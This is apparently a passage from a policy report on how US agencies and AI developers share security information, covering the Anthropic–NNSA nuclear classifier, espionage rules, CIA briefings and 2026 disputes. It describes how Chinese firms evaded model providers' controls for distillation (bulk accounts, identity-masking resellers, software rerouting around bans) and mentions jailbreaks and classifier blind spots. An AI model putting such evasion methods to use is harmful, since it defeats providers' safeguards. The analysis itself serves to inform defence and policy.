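In 1979 the government used this law against a magazine, *The Progressive*. Howard Morland, a writer, had interviewed scientists and officials and combined what he learned into an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government accepted that the science was publicly available, but argued that nobody had disclosed certain concepts together. A judge temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so the higher courts never decided whether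 the law could stop a private writer from publishing such an article.

An AI model can combine public sources much as Morland did. Zhang and Henderson think an answer explaining how to build a nuclear bomb may well be Restricted Data, even if the model learned everything from public documents. If users can extract such information from a model's published weights, the weights might be secret too.

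The criminal offence requires intent to injure the United States, or reason to believe that the information will be used to injure it. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a developer that had publicly warned about its models' nuclear risks might struggle to deny having reason to believe this. That reading would punish companies for being candid. It also rests heavily on the 1979 ruling, which doesn't bind other courts.

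A developer can't thoroughly test its model for nuclear risks by itself. Its staff don't know which answers are secret, so they can't reliably tell a dangerous answer from a wrong one. If the model produced a real secret, the staff would have Restricted Data on an ordinary computer.

### The safeguard that Anthropic built with the NNSA

Anthropic asked the government to help with this problem. Its *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a partnership with the NNSA that began in April 2024 and led to a new classifier, which the company announced in August 2025. The work also fitted official policy. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that in October 2024 President Biden told the Energy Department, which includes the NNSA, and other agencies to test AI models in classified settings.

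For a year, NNSA staff tried to get dangerous answers from Claude in a secure environment. They then listed indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA prepared this list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's team, who used it to build the classifier without seeing the secrets behind the list.

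Anthropic, in turn, didn't want to give the NNSA its users' conversations. To test the classifier without them, it wrote hundreds of artificial prompts based on examples from the NNSA, ran them through the classifier and sent the agency the results. NNSA staff checked whether each label was right, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Its only errors were the 5.2% of dangerous prompts it missed, which made up 3.8% of all prompts. About 73% of the prompts must therefore have been dangerous. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total number of prompts in the test at more than 300, so probably about 80 were harmless.

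Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 50 would get all 80 right about one time in five. Anthropic also notes that its artificial prompts were clear examples, while real conversations often fall into grey areas. The prompts came from the same NNSA material as the classifier, so the test couldn't show how well the classifier would catch a weapons scientist who asked in a way nobody at the NNSA had thought of.

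Anthropic next ran the classifier on a share of real Claude traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. It wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons in news from the Middle East, but a second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, although their prompts were deliberately alarming. Anthropic gives no error rates for real traffic and doesn't describe catching anyone who was trying to build a weapon.

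Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. The forum now has an AI-nuclear group that works with outside experts. The forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* states that the group will publish material only after careful review, because papers on this subject could help someone build a weapon. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell how widely other developers have used Anthropic's method.

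The NNSA gave Anthropic general knowledge that changes slowly, so it didn't matter much that the work took more than a year. The agency didn't have to name a laboratory or protect an employee who was meeting a CIA officer. The project is good evidence that an agency can tell developers what kind of question to worry about, but it shows much less about how to warn them about a particular person at short notice.

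### Whether the method would work for biology

Anthropic believes the partnership could be copied in other areas of national security. Much of the method should transfer to biology. Government scientists could test a model in a secure room and write indicators that the company is allowed to see, and both sides could use artificial prompts to check a classifier built from them. CSET wants CAISI and the national laboratories to continue testing models against classified data on chemical and biological risks, and those tests could supply some of the indicators.

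Biology would be easier in one respect, because no law makes biological weapons information secret from the moment a private company produces it. The White House order also forbids officials to classify basic research that isn't clearly related to national security. A developer could discuss its own findings with uncleared American staff, subject to the export rules.

Separating harmful questions from honest ones is harder. Far more people ask about viruses and toxins than about nuclear weapons design, so the same error rate would produce many more false alarms. A second system could easily dismiss a false alarm triggered by a question about the news, but it would have more trouble with the chikungunya grant application described earlier, because a legitimate vaccine researcher might ask for much the same help.

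The government would also have to choose who writes the list. The NNSA was the obvious authority on nuclear secrets, but knowledge about dangerous biology is spread across health agencies, the armed forces, universities and companies, and much of it is public. Hersman adds that biological threats lack ready-made channels between government and industry, and that real cases of misuse are rare, so scientists have few examples to base indicators on. She wants a joint centre to start with biology, partly because the gap there is so large.

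### Whether agencies classify too much

Some critics would say that these procedures treat a symptom, and that agencies should keep fewer secrets. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* argues that too much secrecy is built into the system and has persisted under both parties. For example, the State Department may agree to release a document, but the CIA may insist on keeping it secret.

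In 2017, officials made 58,501 original decisions to classify something. Staff carried those decisions into new material 49 million times, or roughly 840 times for each original decision. One overcautious judgement can therefore cause a lot of later material to be classified. The government stopped publishing government-wide totals after that year because the agencies' data was so poor.

Officials have reason to withhold information even though the classification rules favour openness. They are supposed to leave something unclassified if they have significant doubt about whether to classify it, and to choose the lower level if they are unsure which level applies. But they may lose a source and end their own careers if they release too much, and they will rarely hear about a developer that could have used the information they withheld.

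The agencies reply that outsiders can't see the harm a disclosure would do. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*, quotes a former official who said that one of the president's officials could release a lot if he was willing to ruin the agencies' hacking methods, endanger relations with other countries and get people killed. An ally that sees its secrets in an American bulletin may also share less next time. The harm falls on people who had no say in the release, and the agency can't undo it.

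Both sides are probably right about different parts of the report. In the invented example, the agency has good reason to protect the employee, the failed attempts and perhaps the laboratory's name. It has less reason to keep the technical step secret, especially if scientists elsewhere already know that the step is difficult. An agency that classifies the whole report Top Secret and writes only a vague tear line withholds more than it needs to.

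Even so, over-classification is unlikely to be the main barrier for developers. Someone would still have to rewrite a correctly classified report, and the company would need a person who could receive it. The NNSA project succeeded without making any weapons secrets public because government experts spent a year finding out what Anthropic needed and then wrote it in a form they could share. Few developers have that kind of help for other threats.

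Agencies could test this by publishing how many tear lines they write for companies, how many requests they refuse and how long they take to respond. If they refuse most requests, the critics are right about the main barrier. If hardly anyone asks, hiring people to make the requests would help more than changing the classification rules.

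## What spy agencies may tell companies about foreign rivals

Even when an official can rewrite a secret report without exposing its source, the agency must still decide whether to share it with a private company. The Chinese firms that try to copy American models also compete with American developers for customers, so intelligence about these firms can help a developer defend itself or make money. American policy treats those two uses very differently.

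### Warnings, assessments and trade secrets

An agency that spies on a foreign AI company might learn three kinds of things an American developer would like to know. The examples in this table are invented.

| Type of information | Example | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of an attack | A Chinese firm is copying your model through accounts bought from a particular reseller | Close the accounts |
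| Assessment of foreign progress | Chinese developers are having trouble training large models on Chinese-made chips | Adjust its own plans |
| Trade secret | The code that one Chinese firm uses to train on those chips | Copy it |

The more detailed an agency's assessment of a foreign company, the closer it comes to revealing a trade secret. If the agency says that a Chinese firm spent six months and $50 million on a particular training method before giving up, an American developer about to try the same method could save that money, even without receiving any code. A warning can also have commercial value. To explain why a firm is copying a model's medical answers, the agency may have to mention that the firm is about to launch a medical product.

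### The rule against spying for commercial advantage

In 2014 President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 28, which barred agencies from collecting "foreign private commercial information or trade secrets" to give "a competitive advantage to U.S. companies and U.S. business sectors commercially". President Biden's Executive Order 14086 repeated the ban in 2022.

Baker (2025), the NSA's chief lawyer in the early 1990s, explains in *Should American Spies Steal Commercial Secrets?* that the ban is narrower than it sounds. Agencies may steal a foreign company's secrets if the secrets go to government policymakers. They may also look for bribery or sanctions evasion, even when exposing it would help American competitors. They may share intelligence with companies for any purpose except competitive advantage. The 2022 order covers signals intelligence, mostly intercepted communications,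 so it may not apply to what a foreign engineer tells a CIA officer in person.

An agency can therefore warn a developer about an attack, because the purpose is protection, but it can't intercept a rival's training code to give to the developer. The rule is less clear for assessments of foreign progress. An agency that gathered one for the president and later showed it to OpenAI could say it didn't collect the information for commercial reasons. But if Baker is right that the ban also limits sharing, the agency would still need a reason for showing it to OpenAI other than helping the company compete.

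American officials have sometimes made the rule sound broader than it is. A Lawfare commentary calls it misleading to suggest that China spies on companies while the United States spies on governments. It quotes James Woolsey, a former CIA director, who said in 2000 that the United States steals secrets from foreign corporations. Whether the American rule allows this depends on why an agency takes the secrets and who receives them.

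### Why the agencies kept to it

The practice predates Obama's directive by decades. In the early 1970s the Nixon administration considered giving intelligence to Detroit's carmakers, which faced growing competition from Japan. The president's intelligence advisory board rejected the idea. According to a later explanation quoted in Rascoff (2015), companies did need such information to compete but should acquire it themselves. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under President Carter, raised the idea again, but his own officers strongly resisted it.

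David Cohen, deputy director of the CIA under Presidents Obama and Biden, gives the reasons for the rule in *The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026), although he thinks they no longer hold. Giving secrets to some firms distorts the market. For most of the Cold War, the technologies that mattered to national security came from government programmes, so helping private companies did little for defence. The United States also led in so many fields that it would have lost more than it gained if every country had accepted commercial spying as normal.

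Intelligence officers had their own objection. One told Robert Gates, who directed the CIA in the early 1990s, that he would give his life for his country "but not for a company". Gates said it was the job of American business to assess foreign competitors, as Rascoff notes.

Obama also hoped that other countries would copy the rule. In 2015 he persuaded China, and then the G20 group of large economies, to condemn hacking for commercial advantage. Baker thinks that effort has failed. He cites the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, who wrote in 2018 that the Chinese state had never come close to stopping its commercial hacking. Baker adds that neither China nor the G20 has renewed its pledge.

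### Deciding which companies to help

When officials raised the idea of commercial spying in the early 1990s, Baker recalls, the agencies' lawyers asked who should receive the secrets. A company based in California may have an influential foreign shareholder, a foreign chief executive or a large business in China. It may protect its network so badly that a foreign intelligence service would soon read anything the agency gave it. It may also be too small or too far behind to use the information. An agency that turned a company away for any of these reasons might have to justify itself to an angry member of Congress, and companies would lobby hard for anything really valuable.

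So few American companies train the most capable AI models that an intelligence agency could brief all of them. But this would help the largest companies against every smaller American competitor. For example, a start-up might spend its last money on a training method that the briefed companies already knew had failed in China.

The same companies also have disputes with the government, which forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. A developer that valued its intelligence briefings might hesitate to contest such an order, even if no official threatened to end the briefings.

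### The CIA's briefings for AI companies

On 8 December 2026 The Washington Post reported that the CIA was passing top-secret intelligence and analysis to leading American AI companies. One current official and two former officials confirmed the programme, according to TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026). The officials, whom the Post didn't name, gave the following account between them:

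- The CIA created a new unit to run the briefings.
- The briefings cover China's AI strategy, where China is advancing or struggling, and which American technologies its spies are trying to get.
- They are meant to help American companies keep their lead over China.
- They go to the main developers of large language models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.
- Congress knows about the programme.

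The Post couldn't confirm which companies take part or how detailed the material is. The CIA declined to comment, and the companies either declined or didn't respond. Stan notes that the Post disclosed its own content partnership with OpenAI.

This account includes two of the three kinds of information. Telling a company which of its technologies Chinese spies want is a warning, and describing where China is struggling is an assessment. None of the officials is reported as saying that the CIA hands over trade secrets, but outsiders can't rule it out without knowing how much detail the agency shares.

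The stated aim is harder to reconcile with the rule. Keeping American companies ahead of Chinese ones sounds much like giving them a competitive advantage, and TechSpot reports that the CIA declined to explain how the programme fits Biden's order. The CIA could argue that AI matters so much to national security that the commercial benefit is incidental, that the material came from human sources, or that it collected everything for the government first. During the Cold War, the agency gave stolen Soviet weapons plans to American defence contractors, but they were designing aircraft and missiles to defeat Soviet ones, whereas AI developers sell most of what they make to the public.

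Top-secret briefings are more useful when an executive can act on the information without involving her staff. A chief executive who hears that Chinese developers are short of chips can use that when deciding how much to spend or how soon to release a model. But if she hears that a Chinese firm is copying her company's model through a particular reseller, she needs her engineers to act, and most of them aren't cleared to know. A channel that reaches only a few executives may therefore help companies compete more than it helps them protect their models, unless the CIA also writes less classified summaries, known as tear lines, for the engineers.

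### China's answer

China's foreign ministry said on 9 December it was "gravely concerned". Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, accused American agencies of treating competition as a security issue and stealing other countries' trade secrets. She also called for open development of AI instead of attempts at "technological monopoly", according to Xinhua's *Relevant parties should join hands to ensure AI development* (2026).

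China had made a more detailed complaint three months earlier. On 8 September Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said publicly that the United States was spying on China more broadly. He argued that information held by Chinese AI, semiconductor and biotechnology companies can count as intelligence because the two countries compete economically. *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, noted that The New York Times had called such openness rare.

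China's commerce ministry responded on 11 September in *中方正告美方* (2026), a statement that cited the 2014 directive and the 2022 order and accused the United States of ignoring its own limits. The accusation was weak at the time, because Ellis was talking about collecting secrets from companies, which the rule allows if the secrets stay with the government. It looks stronger now that American companies are reportedly receiving some of the results.

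Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026) reports that the ministry also threatened to punish offenders under China's Counter-Espionage Law. Employees of a developer that accepts CIA briefings might reasonably worry about travelling to China. In October the ministry published draft rules to protect Chinese trade secrets from foreigners, and China's science ministry proposed export limits on 14 technologies in AI and other fields.

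### The case for dropping the rule

Cohen wants the United States to lift the ban formally. He argues mainly that the most important technologies now come from private companies, so a company that falls behind can weaken the whole country. He also thinks the United States handicaps itself by refusing to do what others do. One think tank counted 224 cases of Chinese-sponsored espionage against the United States from 2000 to 2023, more than half of them aimed at commercial technology. Allies have spied on American businesses too. French intelligence reportedly hid microphones in the first-class seats of Air France jets to listen to American executives.

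Cohen would target only adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and share the results only in designated fields of frontier technology, according to *CIA前高官直说了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha. In his essay, he also calls for strict oversight so that the intelligence doesn't damage competition or serve anyone's political or personal interests.

Baker reaches a similar conclusion more cautiously. He would start with industries that China has already targeted for national security reasons, because the government finds it easier to justify helping companies under attack. Companies would need to be capable of winning and to have cleared staff, a facility clearance, audited cybersecurity and limits on foreign investors. In April 2025 he expected defence contractors to be the most likely customers, so the CIA's reported choice of AI companies goes further than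 he predicted.

Baker's conditions come partly from his view of how intelligence becomes useful. He tells a story about the first American war against Iraq, when agencies had produced many reports on the country's leaders, society and army. A general about to send heavy tanks into the desert said he only needed to know how deep the sand was, and nobody could tell him. Similarly, a CIA officer won't know which detail of a Chinese training method matters unless engineers keep explaining what they need. Useful warnings also depend on such conversations, as the year-long nuclear project between Anthropic and the NNSA showed, and nobody has to drop the rule to have them.

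Baker also describes how sharing secrets with companies can go wrong. He believes that Chinese generals who hacked Western companies began selling the results to the highest bidder, and that this may explain why China later moved the work from its army to its Ministry of State Security. He admits that he may be mistaken, but an American officer who learns what a secret is worth to a company may also think about working there later.

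Guancha reports a related objection from Peter Chase, a former American diplomat now at the German Marshall Fund. He says corruption is the most obvious danger once the government has something to give companies, and that choosing the recipients could become a mess. He also argues that innovation depends on companies trusting governments with their secrets, and asks who would apply for patents in a country known for stealing technology. Patents are published anyway, so his argument is stronger for the confidential data that companies give regulators.

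Dropping the rule could also cause trouble with Europe, because the EU relied partly on Biden's order when it approved transfers of Europeans' data to the United States. Baker thinks European law requires Washington to list legitimate aims for surveillance but doesn't require it to forbid this one. That may be right, but anyone challenging the approval would certainly point to the change. Limiting the change to a few adversaries, as Cohen proposes, would help because few European companies would have reason to fear becoming targets.

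Cohen makes a serious case that the old reasons for the rule have weakened, but it is mainly a case for helping American companies compete, and it does little to show that the rule stops agencies from warning them about threats. The rule already allows warnings, and agencies gave AI companies a public one in September 2026 while it was in force. Lifting the rule might even make warnings harder to get, because the few analysts who understand AI would have a second task, and companies would probably ask for trade secrets before asking for warnings.

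### How long the distillation warning took

The September warning was about distillation. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, so the dispute is only about distilling someone else's model without permission.

| Date | What happened | Time before the agencies' advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 or earlier | Chinese firms were distilling American models, according to the agencies | At least 20 months |
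| Early 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly accused Chinese firms | About 4½ to 8 months |
| 23 April 2026 | A White House memorandum promised to share intelligence with AI companies | 138 days |
| 8 September 2026 | The NSA, CISA and FBI published their advisory | None |

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote the April memorandum. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that he alleged the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to avoid detection and jailbreaks to expose proprietary information. The administration promised to share intelligence with American AI companies, coordinate more closely with them and develop best practices for detecting distillation, according to Open Magazine's *White House Warns of Chinese 'Industrial-Scale' Campaigns to Steal US AI Capabilities*.

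The memorandum gave developers little to act on, at least in public. It named no firms and announced no immediate sanctions, according to Particle News' *White House accuses China of industrial scale distillation*. Diplomacy may have been one reason, since President Trump was due to visit Beijing a few weeks later.

### What the agencies added

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the advisory as the government's most detailed public account so far. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Axios's summary of the developers' earlier accusations listed only DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, although the developers may have named others.

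*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) estimates that six Chinese firms took billions of tokens (short pieces of text) in millions of exchanges with models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. DeepSeek used the results to train its V3 and R1 models, and Alibaba used them to improve its Qwen models. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the firms' development strategy.

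They also explain how the firms got access to the models. Some bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of engineers. Others used cloud providers, or resellers that automatically disguise the customer's identity. A grey market of "transfer stations" passed on requests from places where the American companies don't offer their models. When a developer blocked one route, software switched the requests to another. The firms also tested the quality of the answers to check whether a developer was secretly giving them bad ones.

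Comparing several developers' records can reveal activity that looks ordinary to each developer alone. In a hypothetical case, a firm that wants eight million answers spreads its requests evenly over 20,000 accounts at four American developers. Each account needs only 400 answers, or two a day for 200 days, which an ordinary customer might ask for. Each developer sees 5,000 unremarkable accounts. Someone who could compare all four developers' records might notice that the accounts came through the same reseller and were used to ask the same kinds of question.

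Much of the information in the advisory probably came from the developers, because they hold the records of requests to their own models. Each developer mostly learned what had happened to the others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could have shared those details with each other directly, but it is uncertain whether the law would protect them, because distillation may not count as a cyberattack under the 2015 Act. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* says the government alleges illegal distillation, but in their summary the agencies refer to violations of the companies' terms of use.

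The agencies' clearest contribution was their judgement that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. This claim is limited because officials can know what a company is doing without having ordered it. The information about tests for bad answers may also have come from the agencies, since a firm would run those tests on its own computers after receiving the answers.

China's embassy in Washington rejected the broader accusation in the April memorandum as baseless, Particle News reports. The commerce ministry responded to Ellis in a statement on 11 September, three days after the advisory, but didn't mention distillation. It said China's advances in AI came from the hard work of Chinese researchers and companies. That doesn't address the specific charge, because hardworking engineers can still train models on a rival's outputs.

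### Whether the warning came in time

The public advisory came far too late to protect particular models. DeepSeek had released V3 and R1 by the end of January 2025, more than 19 months before the agencies described how it had trained them. Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, according to Just Security. If that is right and the copied answers were good enough, a Chinese firm could have closed most of that gap in the time between the memorandum's promise and the advisory's publication.

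The advisory's description of methods has more lasting value than a list of suspicious accounts, which is useless once the firm has moved to new ones. A developer that learns about the automatic switching knows that banning accounts one at a time won't work. It might instead watch for groups of accounts that appear just after a ban, or ask cloud providers to check who their customers are. The agencies marked the advisory for unrestricted sharing, so both engineers without security clearances and the Chinese firms could read it.

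These dates show only how long the government took to speak publicly. TechSpot notes that American agencies regularly brief companies in private about threats to their intellectual property, often hiding the source. The largest developers may have received the important parts soon after April, or even earlier. A smaller developer that nobody briefed would have had to wait until September.

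## Why each side holds back when sharing is allowed

Secrecy rules and privacy law only partly explain why developers and agencies don't share information with each other. A developer may still withhold a report it could lawfully send, or an agency a warning it has already cleared for release, sometimes for good reasons.

### What a developer stands to lose

When a developer reports that a hacker used its model, it also reveals how well its own safeguards worked. If a company tells the FBI that a foreign group used its model for two months, the FBI will probably ask why nobody noticed sooner. Developers publish such cases, but they choose the date and the wording. A company that reports a case early to a government gives up much of that control.

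Written reports can also become evidence in court. British Columbia's case against OpenAI depends heavily on the company's own review of the Tumbler Ridge killer's account. A company that had never reviewed the account would have been harder to blame. In October 2026, a group of American state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Lawyers in a case like that would want the company's internal records of misuse.

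A useful description of a jailbreak has to explain what the safeguard looks for and how the user got around it. Hackers and competitors would value that information, and the agency that receives it may also be testing competitors' models.

Developers also worry about how foreign customers will react. A German bank may accept that an American developer reported a Chinese spy but still object to the developer regularly talking to the NSA about its customers. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, notes that Microsoft has tried to reassure Brussels by promising to go to court if a government ordered it to suspend its services. Such a promise would be less convincing from a developer known for volunteering reports.

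Some employees might also object to sharing. In 2018 thousands of Google staff signed a letter against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and Google let the contract end. AI engineers who dislike working with intelligence agencies can easily find other jobs. But the Google protest was about using AI in war, and staff may feel differently about reporting dangerous users. Employees can also push a developer towards sharing, as in the Tumbler Ridge case, where reviewers reportedly wanted to call the police.

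The biggest deterrent is probably a company's fear that a government will use its report against it. Suppose a developer tells government scientists that its new model gives unusually good advice on growing viruses, hoping for help with its safeguards. The government might instead delay the model's release, or pass the finding to a regulator that is already investigating the company.

### What an official stands to lose

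An official who approves a warning can lose their career if it exposes a source but gets little credit if it works, because it is hard to prove that an attack would have happened if the developer hadn't closed some accounts. The same imbalance encourages over-classification.

Agencies also have a reason to keep some flaws secret, because they use those flaws to collect intelligence. Suppose the NSA finds a trick that makes a Chinese model reveal other users' prompts, and the same trick works on American models. If the NSA warns American developers, they can repair their models, but the Chinese developer may notice the repair and copy it, and the NSA would then lose the use of the trick. If the NSA stays silent, American users remain exposed to anybody else who finds it.

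Keeping a software flaw secret can lead to serious harm. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted hospitals in Britain and computers in many other countries. It spread through a Windows flaw that the NSA had reportedly exploited for years, until somebody stole the agency's tool and published it. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but many organisations hadn't installed it. Officials from several agencies now decide together whether to disclose newly discovered software flaws, under rules that favour disclosure. Those rules date from 2017, so they weren't written with chatbot jailbreaks in mind.

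### What a small risk of punishment does

A modest risk can stop a company from sending a valuable report. In a made-up example, suppose a report is worth $10 million to the public because it helps an agency prevent an attack, but only $0.2 million to the company that sends it. If the company thinks there is a 2% chance that the report will lead to a $50 million penalty, its expected penalty is $1 million. That is more than the report is worth to the company, so it could decide not to send it.

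| Chance of a penalty | Expected cost to the company | Company's net result if it shares | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1 million | Loses $0.8 million | Stays silent |
| 1% | $0.5 million | Loses $0.3 million | Stays silent |
| 0.2% | $0.1 million | Gains $0.1 million | Shares |

In the first row, the public loses a $10 million benefit because the company wants to avoid an expected loss of $0.8 million. The company breaks even when the chance of a penalty is 0.4%, since 0.4% of $50 million equals its $0.2 million gain from sharing. Halving the risk from 2% to 1% therefore wouldn't change its decision. A vague promise to treat companies fairly might reassure executives a little without leading to any more reports.

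The calculation leaves out the cost of staying silent. If a company that stays silent has a 1% chance of a $100 million court judgment, its expected loss is $1 million. Sharing has an expected loss of only $0.8 million, so the company shares even when the risk of a penalty is 2%. British Columbia's lawsuit may make other developers more willing to share, whether or not the province wins.

A company may also worry less about a fine than about the government taking its model offline. A model that brings in $5 billion a year earns $50 million in less than four days. An 18-day shutdown would cost the company about $250 million in revenue, even if every customer came back afterwards.

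Nobody at the company knows that the risk is 2%, so executives have to guess, probably from how the government has treated their competitors. The risk also depends on what the report is about. A government has little reason to punish a developer for reporting a foreign hacker, but much more reason if the developer admits that its own model did something dangerous. The decision whether to report often falls to a lawyer, who may be blamed if a report backfires but seldom if the company never sends one.

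The $10 million in the example also depends on the report being correct. If a lower risk of punishment led to many more mistaken reports, some of the benefit would disappear.

Five disputes in 2026 give some idea of how these incentives work in practice. They are imperfect evidence because a company's decision not to report something usually leaves no public trace, which makes continued cooperation much easier to see than lost cooperation.

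### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. They then disagreed about how the military could use Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that its technology would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

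In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). On 5 March the Pentagon formally told the company that it was a risk to the military supply chain (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It's Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). By June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models and said it would no longer depend on one provider, according to Fortune (2026).

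Anthropic called the designation unprecedented for an American company and said it was "historically reserved for US adversaries". It also argued that the restriction was narrow, and that a defence contractor couldn't use Claude directly in its Pentagon contracts but could still use it for everything else.

The courts have disagreed, partly because the Pentagon relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the Pentagon had enough grounds to treat continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

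The dispute damaged trust. In its share sale prospectus, Anthropic warned of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and said that customers might delay buying its products. Even so, it kept sharing important findings with the NSA, which is part of the department that had blacklisted it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic was among the companies that told the agency about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, in private conversations that had been going on since the summer.

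The Pentagon acted because Anthropic had insisted on conditions in a contract, not to punish it for a report. Other developers may still see the case as a warning against annoying the government. RUSI points out that a company the government has just called a supply-chain risk has little leverage to refuse when officials ask for voluntary access to its models. Some of the cooperation that followed may therefore come from fear of a second dispute rather than goodwill.

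### Eighteen days without Mythos and Fable

On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for "any foreign national", including the company's own foreign employees. Fable 5 had come out three days earlier. Anthropic shut the models down for everybody because it couldn't easily comply in any other way. Access returned on 30 June.

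The government said it was concerned about technologies essential to national security. The two sides also disagreed about how serious a jailbreak was. Officials thought adversaries could exploit it, while Anthropic considered it narrow. A shared set of tests could have helped settle that disagreement.

In the short term, the order led to more exchange of technical information. Fortune reports that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington the following weekend to argue against it. After a G7 meeting, news emerged that the company and the White House were working on a common way to judge the severity of flaws in AI models. This could make it less risky for developers to report flaws later, since they would have a better idea of which ones might lead to a shutdown.

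The longer-term effect on trust was worse. Hersman describes the government's control as "seemingly punitive and arbitrary" and says trust between the two sides is running low. A developer that finds a jailbreak in its own model now has to consider that telling an agency might get the model taken off the market. This gives it a strong reason to fix the flaw before mentioning it, or to describe it in the mildest terms that are still true.

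The public accounts don't establish that Anthropic suffered because it reported the jailbreak. If officials or an outside researcher found it, silence wouldn't have protected the company, but talking to the government early might have.

The order also showed foreign customers that a decision in Washington could cut off their access to an American model overnight. RUSI expects this to strengthen calls in Europe for home-grown AI and to make Chinese models more attractive elsewhere. If that happens, American developers will see less of what foreign users are doing and have less to report.

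The government may also be holding back other models without saying so. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, and compares the NSA's hidden role to "a secret regulatory regime". This secrecy makes it harder for a developer to estimate the risk of submitting a model, and an executive who has heard only rumours may assume the worst. Knowing that officials had held back, say, two models out of 50, and why, would let the executive make a reasonable judgment about submitting the next one.

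### The contract clause in the June memorandum

A week before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). Section 3(b) requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or substantially change an AI system the military depends on unless the government knows and approves. Section 3(b) also applies to subcontractors.

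The government has a reasonable, if limited, argument that soldiers shouldn't discover mid-operation that a supplier has switched off their software. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz both connect the contract provisions to the dispute with Anthropic. Nguyen, a former NSA official, describes them as a way for the government to gain leverage over a technology it can't build itself. Horowitz, who worked on military AI policy at the Pentagon, asks how the United States benefits from losing a leading AI company's talent and technology.

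The memorandum makes some allowance for this. An agency can keep a contract for up to a year if it needs the relationship for national security, and the memorandum lists sharing threat intelligence as one of the valid reasons. The White House evidently saw that a contract dispute could cut off useful information.

The exception has drawbacks, though. The head of the agency has to report each use of it in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days, and can't delegate the task. An agency head who keeps working with a company that the president has publicly attacked may have to defend that choice to the president's own staff. A year is also a short time for this kind of work, since a newly sponsored engineer would typically spend more than half of it waiting for a Secret clearance.

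A developer doesn't need a government contract to send the FBI a tip, so the clause does little to stop reports from companies. It could do more harm to the sharing of warnings by agencies. A company that loses its last classified contract may also lose its reason for holding a facility clearance, and the agency could then give it only unclassified warnings.

Agencies report their exceptions to the White House, but the memorandum doesn't require them to tell the public, so outsiders can't count how many contracts continued because of threat intelligence. The memorandum also promises partnerships with willing companies, so the same document may both offer an AI developer help and threaten its contracts.

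### The consumer regulator's demands

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of September 2026. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the investigation came amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies hadn't previously disclosed. On 14 October the commission sent each company more than 50 pages of demands for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, the day the company was pitching its shares to investors.

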